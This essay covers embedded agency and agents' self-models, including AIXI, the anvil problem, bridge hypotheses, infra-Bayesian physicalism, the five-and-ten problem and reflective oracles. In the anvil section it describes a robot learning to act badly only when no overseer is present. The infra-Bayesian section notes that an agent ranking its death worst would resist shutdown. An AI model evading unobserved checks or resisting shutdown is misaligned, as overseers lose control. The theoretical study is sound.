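# Self-modelling agents: how an agent's model of itself affects its goals and its boundaries

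## What it means for an agent to have a model of itself

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is something that acts in an environment, and its self-model is the part of its knowledge that represents the agent itself. A chess program can do without a self-model because the program is not part of the board. A robot that drives around an office needs some facts about itself to predict what will happen next, because it has a weight and a battery, it blocks doorways, and anyone can switch it off.

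One strong view of how much the content of a self-model affects an agent's behaviour is that changing the units in which the agent describes the world, including the unit it calls "I", can alter its behaviour more than changing its reward function. To judge this view, we first need to define "units" and "reward function", which we can do using the example of a small robot.

### A robot that collects cans

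*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive home to recharge. All it knows about its situation is whether its battery is high or low. Searching on a low charge may drain the battery, and then someone has to rescue the robot. The robot gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

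The robot's *reward function* is the rule that assigns those numbers, one to each situation or step, and the robot tries to make their total large. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, after any history. The reward function is only one of the things that determine the policy. Another is the *world model*, which is whatever the robot uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its actions.

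Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and waiting brings in one (the chapter doesn't specify either number). Let β be the probability that a low battery survives a search. Looking one step ahead, the robot's expected reward from searching is 2β − 3(1 − β), which is higher than the reward from waiting only if β is above 0.8. If the battery ages and β falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the better choice switches from searching to waiting, even though the rewards haven't changed.

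That is an ordinary change of belief, but the belief is about the robot's own battery, so even this toy example has a self-model, which consists of the single number β. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues more generally that a physically embodied agent's world model must represent the agent as a subsystem of the world it is modelling.

A world model's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to describe the world. The robot's ontology has two states, "high" and "low". An engineer could replace them with a hundred levels of charge, or add the positions of cans and people. An ontology's *units* are the items it treats as single things, including the item for the robot if there is one.

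A *utility function* assigns a number to each state or history of the world as the agent's ontology describes it. For example, a robot's utility function might assign higher numbers to states with fewer cans on the floor, so the robot would gain nothing by dropping a can. Rewards aren't tied to the ontology in this way. If a sensor in the gripper issued +1 whenever the gripper closed on a can, the robot could earn the reward twice by dropping a can and picking it up again. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, recommended building agents with utility functions defined over their models of the world, so that they would have no motive to tamper with their own observations. Hibbard gives the example of being content when the dogs are out of sight and silent, because they are probably resting in the kitchen, even without seeing that they are happy. But a goal defined this way depends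 on the ontology, and a new ontology may lack the terms in which the goal is stated. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*.

### AIXI, a learner with no place in its world

The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent has no self-model at all, or at least no part that anyone can point to. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent, called AIXI, in one line, which in slightly condensed notation is:

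$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In each cycle the agent takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. The current cycle is *k*, the last is *m*, and the subscript 1:*m* marks a sequence from the first cycle to the last.

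The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that stands for one way the environment might work, and *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Given *q* and a sequence of actions, *U* returns a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum includes the programs whose output matches a given sequence and weights each by 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI learns because programs that don't match its history drop out of this sum. The square bracket adds up the reward from the current cycle to the last, cycle *m*. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs describe how AIXI plans. It averages over what the environment might return, assumes it will take the best action at the next step, averages again, and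 so on to cycle *m*. The "arg max" then selects the action with the highest resulting score.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when simpler environments are likelier in just this way, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can build it.

The formula represents the agent only by its actions, *a*. A program *q* may contain a robot-shaped object with a camera on top, and AIXI could learn that a certain action is followed by that object's wheels turning. But the actions come from the "arg max", which is outside every program in the sum. A program can ignore the actions after some point, but it can't stop them from being produced, so no program describes a world in which the machine that chooses them has broken. As Yudkowsky writes in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*,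 nothing that happens in such a universe can kill the agent or modify its processing, since the universe can only send it sensory information. Eating a psychedelic mushroom would break the rules of the model, because the mushroom would change the agent's processing.

In a 2012 article, Hutter asks whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm, and he leaves the question open. He then imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain and a reward that depends partly on battery level, and asks whether it could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in. Part of the answer follows from AIXI's formula. The robot could learn that a flat battery comes before a long run of low rewards, but it could not represent the flat battery as the point at which it stops choosing actions.

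AIXI is the standard example of a *dualistic agent*, one modelled as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. AIXI is not unusual in this respect. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for having a canonical mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent.

### Alexei and Emmy

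*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no function to feed inputs into, and her choice of action is one more fact about the world she is reasoning about. Alexei corresponds to AIXI, while Emmy is an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the environment it models and acts on. The paper lists four features of such agents, and the can-collecting robot, taken as a physical machine, has all of them.

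- It has no well-defined inputs and outputs. Its motors warm the room and its bulk makes people step aside, and neither effect is on its list of actions.
- It is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an exact description of the office, let alone of the office and itself. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head."
- It can reason about itself and improve itself, for example by working out that its map is bad and making a better one.
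- It consists of the same kind of parts as everything around it, and whatever can corrode a filing cabinet can corrode the robot.

These features are connected. The robot can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much bigger than the robot may contain a second copy of it, which would make it unclear which outputs are its own. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the size difference by defining the agent as an automaton that the environment's dynamics simulate. The environment necessarily has more capacity than anything running inside it, so nobody has to impose a limit on the agent by hand.

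Demski and Garrabrant accept idealisations but object that AIXI removes what they want to study. AIXI's sum includes only computable programs, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no program in the sum matches a world that contains AIXI. In such a world, AIXI lacks a *grain of truth*, which requires an agent to give the true description of its world a probability above zero. They concede that this does limited damage to prediction, because AIXI's total error stays within a fixed bound of any computable predictor's, whatever the world is like. But the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume the grain of truth.

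An embedded agent's self-model is smaller than the agent, so it has to group parts together. A robot, for example, cannot track each of its own transistors. It must treat some collection of parts as one unit, and more than one grouping would work. The agent therefore cannot represent itself without choosing units.

### Which thing, what next, and how far

*an informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, a short post from a research programme on AI alignment, describes an embedded agent as dividing the world into "the agent", "the external world" and the dynamics between them, and as having a self-model that covers the agent and its relation to the rest. This description raises three separate questions.

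**Which thing am I?** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a story in which the philosopher John Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he is making a mess. Eventually Perry realises that he is that shopper, stops, and rearranges the sack. His goal never changed, and he already knew that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. In a companion case, a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both hikers agree on who is under attack, yet one curls into a ball and the other runs for help. These cases are invented, but the behaviour in them is hard to explain without a belief that has "I" in it.

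The robot can be in Perry's position. If two identical robots are in the office and each has a map from a ceiling camera, one might know that the robot by the lift is nearly out of charge and go on searching, because it does not know that it is the robot by the lift. It lacks the *referent of "I"*, the object, process or collection that an agent's self-model identifies as the agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) also includes persistence in its definition of a self-conception, by which the agent identifies something as itself and judges whether that thing survives given operations. If an engineer copies the robot's program into a new chassis and scraps the old one, a robot that counts itself as the program and a robot that counts itself as the chassis will disagree about whether the original robot survived.

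An agent that predicts its own actions with the same model it uses to predict the rest of the world is doing *self-prediction*. This is a different task from predicting the world. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference by separating three models: one that predicts observations from actions, one that predicts the agent's actions from observations, and one of the whole interaction as it actually runs. In the paper's example, the environment is a hidden coin. The agent can toss the coin again or leave it as it lies, and after each action it gets an unreliable reading of the face. A model that predicts the readings under every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because an agent might leave the coin alone for any length of time and each further reading shifts the odds. The agent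 in the example has only three memory states, so a model of it needs finitely many states. It also never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so a model of the interaction needs finitely many states too.

So an agent that takes its own habits as given can use a much smaller ontology. But it then has no account of what would have happened if it had left the coin alone ten times, and an agent needs such accounts to choose between actions.

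An agent that knows which thing it is must still work out how far that thing extends. A robot may know that it is the one by the lift and still have to decide whether its detachable bin is part of it. Demski and Garrabrant consider a harder case, in which two robots have the same source code and the same experiences and will therefore choose alike. Each robot may think that it controls both robots' actions or only its own, depending on where it draws its boundary. In some well-known problems of decision theory, these two views lead to different choices.

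### The agent's line and the theorist's line

A *self-boundary* is the line an agent's own model draws between the agent and everything else, as the robot's model does in the last example. An *observer's boundary* is the line an outside theorist draws between agent and environment, which the agent need not represent. For example, an engineer can draw a line around a thermostat, even though the thermostat has no representation of that line.

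Observers have a good deal of freedom in where they draw an agent's boundary. The textbook section *Agents and Environments* counts both the body and its controller as part of the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places motors, sensors, muscles and skeleton in the environment, because it treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent. That rule also places the can-collecting robot's battery in the environment, although the battery is the only thing the robot's self-model represents. The same chapter includes an exercise on whether a driver's actions are muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, the torque on the tyres or the choice of destination, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

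In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries and that important quantities, including which policy is optimal, can change with the choice of boundary. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, though the point about optimal policies rests on an earlier mathematical result. Redrawing the boundary of a finished robot changes its description but not its behaviour. If the robot is still in training, the engineer's choice of boundary determines what counts as an action and what counts as a state, and so what the robot can learn to do. A self-boundary affects the robot's behaviour directly, because it is part of the model that the robot plans with.

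### Three meanings of "units"

The claim that a change of units can alter behaviour more than a change of reward function can be read in three ways, depending on what "change of units" means.

When an agent's model of the world changes, the states its goal is defined over may change too. A robot whose goal is a floor clear of cans might start to model the world in terms of aluminium, plastic and glass, with no category for "can". A person or a procedure then has to determine whether a crushed half-can counts as a can.

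An agent's model of itself may change which entity the agent counts as "I". Suppose two robots in a fleet each have the goal that "I" collect as many cans as possible. They will race each other to the same can if each counts only its own chassis as "I", but they will split the floor between them if each counts the whole fleet.

A change in an agent's self-model may move the boundary between agent and environment, which determines what the agent treats as its own choice and what it treats as something to predict. This boundary can move even when what the agent means by "I" stays the same. For example, a robot may count its worn gripper as part of itself and still do better by predicting when the gripper will slip than by planning as though it always moved as commanded.

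One could object that the engineer in the fleet example only changed the reward, from cans in this bin to cans in either bin, and called it a change of self. The objection has force because, as Abel, Barreto and their co-authors point out, any system with inputs and outputs can be described as pursuing some goal. So for any behaviour that a change of units causes, somebody can write down a goal that would have caused the same behaviour. A fair test therefore has to fix in advance which edits count as edits to the units and which as edits to the reward. It also needs a common measure of how far behaviour moved, because the claim is that one kind of edit can move it "more". Since the claim is only about what can happen, one clear case would be enough to support it.

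AIXI cannot be used to test the claim, because none of the three kinds of unit can change in it. Its goal is a sum of reward signals, and de Blanc observes that the set of possible signals stays the same however much the agent learns. Its formula has no term that refers to the agent itself, and its definition fixes the division between actions and percepts. Any evidence for the claim therefore has to come from agents more like Emmy.

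## Thought experiments on missing and excessive self-knowledge

A robot with AIXI for a brain could learn a great deal about its own body and still be unable to represent the point at which it stops choosing actions. The *anvil problem* is whether the robot's world model gives it any reason not to drop an anvil it has lifted over its own head.

### The anvil problem

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) presents the argument as a dialogue between Rob B and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia asks what the robot would expect to experience after the blow, and Rob B answers that it depends on the robot's history. If it has spent its whole life in a lab, it will probably expect to go on seeing the lab. If it has noticed that grit on the camera lens blurs its view, it may expect to see better once the camera is out of the way. It won't expect its experiences to end, because AIXI's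 formula computes every future action from an intact memory of everything that has happened so far.

Xia first proposes that engineers give the robot more data by running a scanner over its transistors and feeding the readings into its input. Rob B replies that the robot would learn to predict the readings but would still treat its next action as the product of undamaged memories.

Xia then suggests training, in which a human lowers the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. But this teaches the robot what its trainers think is dangerous, and they may be wrong. Similarly, if the robot is punished slightly for approaching the edge of a cliff, that doesn't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and a curious agent might go over the edge to find out. Worse, the robot may notice that it is punished only when somebody's hand is near the button, which gives it a reason to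 go over the edge when nobody is there.

Xia's last idea is to include death in AIXI's hypotheses by letting some of its programs halt or print a special "DEATH" symbol for ever. Rob B objects that AIXI would give such programs too little weight. AIXI favours short programs, and for any program that reproduces the robot's history and then prints "DEATH" for ever, a shorter one reproduces the same history and carries on as before. A robot that has never died also has little evidence that an anvil would end its experiences.

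Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that AIXI has a place for death after all. Some of its programs never produce another output, so the probabilities it gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step:

$$L(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

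Here *h* is the history so far, *a* is the action, and ν gives the probability of each percept *e*. An agent stops acting once it stops receiving percepts, which is a reasonable definition of death for something that consists only of a policy.

They proved that dying in this sense is worth exactly as much to the agent as entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. If a robot knows its environment and expects a reward of 0.5 at each of ten remaining steps, living is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −5 while death is still worth 0, so the robot seeks death, even though adding a constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged.

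This trivial edit to the reward function turns a self-preserving agent into a self-destroying one only because the model holds the value of death at zero. If the world model included death as a state with its own reward, and that reward shifted with the others, the same edit would change nothing. How much a change of reward matters can therefore depend on what the self-model contains, so the example is not clear evidence against the view that units matter more than rewards.

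Martin and his co-authors also found that the more often AIXI survives a dangerous activity, the safer it believes the activity is. Suppose an activity kills the robot one time in ten. AIXI compares this hypothesis with another in which the world is the same except that nothing is fatal. Each time the robot survives, the odds on the dangerous world are multiplied by 0.9, so after fifty survivals they are about a two-hundredth of what they were. Only the robot's death would count in favour of the dangerous world, and the robot can't learn from that. But a robot that has never gone near the cliff can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

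So AIXI can assign a probability to its own death, but it can't represent a world that continues afterwards, such as an office in which people step around a broken robot. It models death as a program that stops producing output, which ends the whole simulated world.

### Bridges between experience and physics

Bensinger wanted agents to learn world models that contain the learner. Researchers call the problem of how to do this *naturalized induction*. An agent with such a model could watch an anvil flatten another machine and conclude that an anvil would flatten it too. To draw that conclusion, it has to connect what it knows from the inside, such as its sensor readings and decisions, with a physical object in its model. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) calls a belief that makes this connection a *bridge hypothesis*.

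His example is an imaginary agent named Cai, whose only data are colours that arrive in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai believes it is the centre tile of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the four colours show the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right. One hypothesis is that black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta, but then the laws by which tiles change need several exceptions to fit the data. For example, grey and white neighbours swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black.

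A rival hypothesis puts the exception in the bridge, so that a grey tile looks cyan if it is directly above Cai. The laws then need only one rule, that grey and white neighbours swap. Both hypotheses fit every colour Cai has seen, but they predict different colours in future. Cai therefore has to trade simplicity in its physics against simplicity in its account of its own senses, and it can go too far in either direction. With complicated enough bridges, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some elaborate experience. If Cai insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

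Bridges can also connect an agent to its hardware. An AI that examined itself under a microscope might find that each of its transistors has a positive or negative voltage, and would then have to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. Bensinger argues that designers shouldn't fix such links in advance, because they aren't certain what the links are and the hardware may change.

One objection to this whole approach is that there is a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". Demski and Garrabrant credit this objection to Caspar Oesterheld. The agent's physical model consists of atoms or fields, while its data consist of items such as "red", so comparing the two is like asking a computer whether a word is larger than a number. Bensinger accepts that there is a type error and proposes bridges to fix it. But a bridge can be right or wrong only if there is a fact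 about which physical process is which experience or computation, and it is hard to say what observation would settle that.

Kosoy and Appel add in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that a bridge makes a hypothesis much longer. The laws of physics may be short, but an agent that has to predict its own camera also needs a translation from quantum fields to pixels. Kosoy called this translation "something monstrous" in an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The added length leads an agent that prefers short hypotheses to favour strange ones.

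Suppose somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera. The agent can describe this very briefly as "all pixels are black", so its theory of the world gets only slightly longer if it adds that a constant of nature changes whenever all pixels are black. A physicist would need a long description to pick out that one camera, and would dismiss the idea that the laws of nature depend on it.

Kosoy and Appel respond by having the agent's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, with no privileged observer. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

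This needs a test for whether a universe is running a given program. Kosoy and Appel provide one, which they call the *bridge transform*. Roughly, a universe runs a program to the extent that the universe's physical state would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one), so the probability that the program isn't running is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, it would provide no evidence that the program was running.

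An "infra-Bayesian" agent represents its uncertainty with sets of probability distributions, because an agent smaller than its world may have no exactly correct hypothesis. It chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected score over the set. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected score is at least as good as that worst case.

The theory handles the anvil problem because a universe can continue after it stops running the agent's code. The bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't, so a goal must never score worse when more of the relevant computations run. A selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, must therefore rank its death as the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel find this odd. They note that it would make it harder to get such an agent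 to shut down, and that people can apparently imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They consider several explanations, including that something is wrong with the formalism and that humans are imperfect physicalists, but don't settle on one.

In both this theory and AIXI, the mathematics of the self-model puts a value on the agent's death, even if the designer never thought about it.

### A map inside its own territory

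An agent that has found itself in its world model still can't include everything about itself in that model. One reason is that the model has limited room. Another, which Bensinger points out, is that an agent that represented itself completely would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on without end.

A self-model can, however, include the agent's whole source code. A program can refer to its own text through a technique called quining, and the code may be much smaller than the machine that runs it. But an agent can know its code without knowing everything the code will do. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent might similarly know the true physics and initial state of its world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

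More memory wouldn't remove every obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody trying to map the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map, and if it shows the road going east, they will build it going west, and vice versa. Every map is therefore wrong, however much the mapmaker knows, for the same reason that "This sentence is not true" can be neither true nor false.

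An agent that predicts its own behaviour can also act on the prediction. If a robot always does the opposite of what it predicts, none of its predictions about itself can be correct. If it also defies predictions it hears from others, nobody can both reliably forecast its choice and tell it the forecast. If the robot instead tends to go along with forecasts, the danger is that several different forecasts may be self-fulfilling, so whoever decides which one to announce controls the robot.

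Randomness sometimes avoids this problem. Two rock-paper-scissors players who could each predict the other's move would be in the same position as the mapmaker. But if both choose each move with probability 1/3, each can know the other's strategy without contradiction. Reflective oracles extend the idea to agents that reason about programs like themselves.

### The five-and-ten problem

So far the agents have known too little about themselves. In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent knows its own source code, and this knowledge leads it to a bad choice. It can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and all it cares about is money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent, A, and its universe, U, as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. In slightly different words, they are:

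```
A():
    for a long but limited time, look for proofs of
        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y, return 5
    if none does, return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

An agent can take 5 or 10, and receives whatever it takes. It searches for a proof that taking the 5 yields more than taking the 10, and takes the 10 if it finds none. Surprisingly, if the search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the 5.

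The reason is a result in mathematical logic, *Löb's theorem*. Write □P for "P is provable". The theorem is:

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that P is true whenever P is provable in that system, then it can prove P. A system can therefore prove that it is trustworthy about P only if it can prove P itself.

Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

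1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach.
2. The agent finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, since P has *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. By its code, it returns 5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10. In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 used only the two programs, which the agent has in front of it, so the agent's formal system can prove this too.
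6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

The agent has proved that if it returns 10, it gets nothing. This is true in the logician's sense, but only because the agent never returns 10. Its mistake is using that statement to predict what would happen if it took the 10. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious and use the term *spurious counterfactual* for the general pattern, in which an agent avoids an action because of a bad forecast and, by avoiding it, never finds out that the forecast was wrong. More thinking doesn't help here, since a long search produced the error.

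A dualistic agent would solve this problem by treating its action as an input to the universe. It would work out that taking the 5 pays 5 and taking the 10 pays 10, and take the 10. Both agents face the same payoffs, but the dualistic agent models its action as something to choose, while the other models its action as a fact to deduce. This is a clear case in which the boundary between agent and environment changes behaviour while the reward stays fixed. It doesn't show that changing the boundary has a larger effect than changing the reward, because swapping the payoffs of the two bills would also make the dualistic agent take the 5.

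### Dividing by zero

Agents that use probabilities run into a related problem. A common way to evaluate an action is to ask how likely each outcome is given that action, using the definition of conditional probability:

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and action})}{P(\text{action})}$$

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, the probability that it takes the 10 is zero, and so is the probability that it takes the 10 *and* gets ten dollars. The formula therefore gives 0/0, which is undefined. The agent has no estimate for the action it rejected and no way to find out that the rejection was a mistake.

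Certainty of this kind is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If an agent knows its code and inputs, and its action follows logically from them, it must be certain of its action before it has compared the alternatives.

### Repairs and what they cost

The agent above takes the 5 partly because of an asymmetry in its code, which returns 5 if it finds a suitable proof and 10 by default. The agent could instead look for any proof of what each action yields and take the better action. The result then depends on which proof it finds first. If the search starts with short proofs, the agent takes the 10, because the proof that 5 yields 5 and 10 yields 10 is very easy. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If someone rewrites the universe as a convoluted program with the same output, the straightforward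 proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

Another suggestion is that no real agent is certain of its own actions, since it can't know its hardware perfectly. A little uncertainty removes the division by zero, but the resulting estimates may be absurd. Suppose a robot always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Given that it goes right, its circuits are certainly damaged, so it predicts that going right would be a disaster and goes left, even if the right path is better. Uncertainty about which problem the agent faces doesn't help much, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for that case.

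*Epsilon-exploration* forces the agent to take each action with some small probability, so that it learns from experience what it gets for taking the 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

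This repair needs many similar problems to learn from, and it works badly for the anvil problem, since an agent that must try every action will eventually try dropping an anvil on itself. It can also give the agent misleading evidence in some situations. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A theft that happens only as a rare random event may not hurt the applicant's chances, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think it worth punishing, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing. The results of random thefts are therefore a bad guide to the results of stealing on purpose.

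In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent evaluates a policy by considering only the possibilities in which its code follows that policy, and looking at the worst case among them. It counts itself as responsible for an action only where the history leading to that action really occurs, which prevents it from trying to control copies of itself that have false memories. The theory requires the agent to leave its own behaviour open when it forms its beliefs. Kosoy and Appel describe their definition as tentative.

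Another option is to give up on self-knowledge here and let the agent treat its action as an input. People reason this way from the outside when they say that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should take the 10. They picture the universe with a gap where the agent would be and try different agents in it. Demski and Garrabrant reply that most of the difficulty is in cutting out the gap. An agent inside the universe isn't given a boundary between itself and everything else, and if its designer draws one, the agent is dualistic again and the anvil problem returns.

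### From a puzzle to a real agent

The five-and-ten problem is a proof about two particular programs. It shows that a sensible-looking decision procedure, in which an agent proves what each action leads to and takes the best one, is incoherent as it stands, but it doesn't show how often agents fail in this way. The proof depends on exact knowledge of the source code and a very long search, and many practical systems have neither. Demski and Garrabrant say they study the problem because it exposes a confusion about what it means for an embedded agent to ask what would happen if it acted differently, even when it only has to choose the larger pile of money. They don't study it because they expect intelligent machines to have trouble inferring their own actions. People make such choices easily, and nobody can fully explain how.

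The anvil problem establishes less, because nobody has derived from AIXI's definition that it would drop the anvil on itself. Rob B's argument supports the weaker conclusion that AIXI has a poor model of its own hardware. Even with a poor model, AIXI might leave the anvil alone because damage to its motors has led to low rewards in the past, or because it expects to gain nothing by dropping it.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) points to a similar gap in work on embedded versions of AIXI. The most direct version uses one model to predict both its own actions and its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this version would fail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that its predictions can go wrong even in a world that just repeats each action back to the agent. However, their proof lets an adversary pick the actions,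 and they don't know whether the agent would ever pick such actions itself.

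## Theorems about agents that predict their own actions

AIXI has trouble recognizing that an anvil could destroy it, because its formula keeps the agent outside every hypothesis about the world. Theorists have tried several ways of including the agent in these hypotheses. For some of them, they have proved results about what the agent learns, whether it predicts its own actions correctly, and how it treats other agents of its kind.

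### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012) went furthest in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They first let the agent share memory with its environment, then had the environment carry out all of the agent's computations. In their final version, the environment can also modify the agent, and it limits the agent's time and memory.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the framework. At each step the environment may produce a new agent, meaning a new program and the hardware to run it. Actions and observations disappear as separate items, and the history of the world becomes a list of agents, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on. The value of a history up to step *t* is:

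$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t}) \Big[ \gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1}) \Big]$$

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces a particular agent next, *u* is the utility function, and γ is a discount that gives later steps less weight.

In this framework, an anvil falling on the agent is an ordinary event in which the environment replaces a working program with one that does nothing, and the list of programs continues. The designer can give that outcome any value, whereas AIXI's mathematics fixes the value of death at zero.

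The formula also lacks the "max" signs that AIXI uses for planning. Somebody chooses the first agent, π₁, by finding the highest-value program under some maximum length, since without a limit the best program might be infinitely long. After that, the environment determines everything that happens, and whatever looks like a decision by the robot is part of what ρ predicts.

So ρ has to contain nearly all the knowledge, and Orseau and Ring admitted that "we greatly lack insight" into it, since ρ amounts to the universe we live in. The framework has no rule for learning ρ, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. To Wyeth and Hutter, the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that so few assumptions can make a useful theory of intelligence.

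Self-reference can also stop an agent from acting. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a follow-up by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI alignment. They showed, in one model based on formal logic, that an agent may put off an important task for ever if it treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. Suppose a robot has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's robot will make sure the button gets pressed, so it waits and never presses the button.

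### The grain-of-truth problem

Later theorists mostly kept AIXI's separate actions and percepts and took on the smaller task of giving the agent a grain of truth, which AIXI lacks in a world that contains agents like itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. Suppose two robots play a game, and each has a list of policies that the other might be following. The first robot works out its best policy, which isn't on the second robot's list, so an engineer adds it. Now the second robot has different beliefs, so it may have a different best policy, which may be missing from the first robot's list. Adding that one may change the first robot's best policy again. The engineer needs lists that already contain the best policies of robots that use those lists. Finding a large class of hypotheses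 with this property is the *grain-of-truth problem*.

A solution came from *reflective oracles*, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In computer science an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can answer. An ordinary oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, and programs that can consult it are beyond its reach. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult the oracle itself. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than *p*?", and for programs that always finish the rules are:

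- If the probability is greater than *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

The last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so that answer is wrong too. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes 70% of the time.

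This is the robot that defies every prediction about itself. The oracle can't tell the program what it will do, but randomness lets the oracle have a correct probability for what the program will do, which is enough for an agent that plans with probabilities.

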